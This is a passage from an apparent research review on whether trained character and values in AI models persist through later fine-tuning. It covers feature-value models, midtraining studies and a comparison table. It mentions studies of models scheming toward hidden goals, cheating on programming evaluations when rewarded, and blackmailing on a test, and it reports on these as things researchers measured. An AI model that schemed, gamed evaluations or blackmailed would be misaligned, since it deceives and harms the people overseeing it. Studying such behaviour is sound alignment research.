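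Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable than it would have been after the second stage alone, and the new feature became much less valuable. Some features were also more salient, meaning that the networks learned to value them more readily. Shape was generally more salient than colour.

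Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the features of the current goal until their sum reaches a target, and then stops. Suppose that the target is 1 and that both features learn equally fast. These are the resulting values:

| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training only on a black cross |
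|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the cross shape already supplies half the target value. Only the other half remains to be learned, and the two features share it, so black ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. Red keeps its value because the second stage doesn't act on it.

Salience can make this inhibition stronger. If the cross shape gains value four times as fast as either colour, its value reaches 0.8 in the first stage. Black then gains only 0.04 in the second stage, instead of the 0.2 it would have gained without the first stage. The inhibition comes from the value the shared feature already has, and a salient feature tends to have more.

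The same thing happened with competing circuits, where a mechanism got little reinforcement if another already covered its examples. Here, an old value leaves little reinforcement for a new one. If this carries over to language models, character training could shape later learning when the trained traits already help to earn the new reward. It would have much less influence when earning the new reward requires acting against those traits.

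The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker than it looks in the table. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the networks' choices almost as well, and each sequence was run only once. The simplest form of the model also can't explain why red might lose value when training stops using it. Brown and Young's full version could, because it allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.

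### Why reports of persistence conflict

Other researchers disagree about how well trained character lasts. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persist through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which the effects of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals) weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities. But they cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* for the finding that some effects of midtraining disappear during later training for capabilities. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and the later stages, and it often uses invented documents about how an AI system behaves.

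*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that midtraining can help under favourable conditions, but that small amounts of later conflicting data can override the motivation it taught. The experiments used three model families, mostly with one run per condition, and relied mainly on one simple setting.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that taught character lasted in some earlier studies because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but their own bug-fixing runs eroded the preference for America without any such reward.

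In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a taught value also faded under later training that did not oppose it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. According to the abstract, this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. In their list of contributions, however, Brazilek and Tidmarsh claim that the change survives conventional fine-tuning, though they may mean a smaller amount of it.

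| What the model was taught | What followed | What survived | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prefer six cheeses | Chat training with no opposing reward | Nearly all of it | Khursheed and colleagues |
| To favour America | The same chat training | 18.8% to 89.0% of choices | Khursheed and colleagues |
| To avoid harm | Rewards for harmful answers in one format | Refusal of most plain requests | Khursheed and colleagues |
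| Never to game an evaluation | Rewards for cheating in programming | Less cheating on mostly written tasks | Khursheed and colleagues |
| Fifteen beneficial traits | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Most alignment outside medicine | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
| A motivation, through documents | Small amounts of conflicting data | Little, since the new data could override it | *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* |
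| Compassion for animals, through documents | 5,000 unrelated examples | No remaining advantage | Brazilek and Tidmarsh |
| To reach an object in a maze | Rewards for reaching a different object | Some value for the first object's features | Brown and Young |

How developers teach a trait may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents alone, while Khursheed and colleagues added worked answers and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which summarises work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but didn't improve results on a separate assessment. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems improved behaviour in situations far from the training material. However, a trait that applies widely when a model first learns it doesn't necessarily last longer.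 The general preference for America applied to companies that the constitution never named, yet it faded sooner than the fixed list of cheeses.

It is also hard to tell from these studies whether more heavily trained traits last longer. In their main experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a 5% share of trait data and didn't test whether a larger share would have protected the traits better. Khursheed and colleagues taught their two preferences in the same three stages but don't report how much each one lowered the training loss. A direct test would give models different amounts of training on the same trait, then give them all the same later training.
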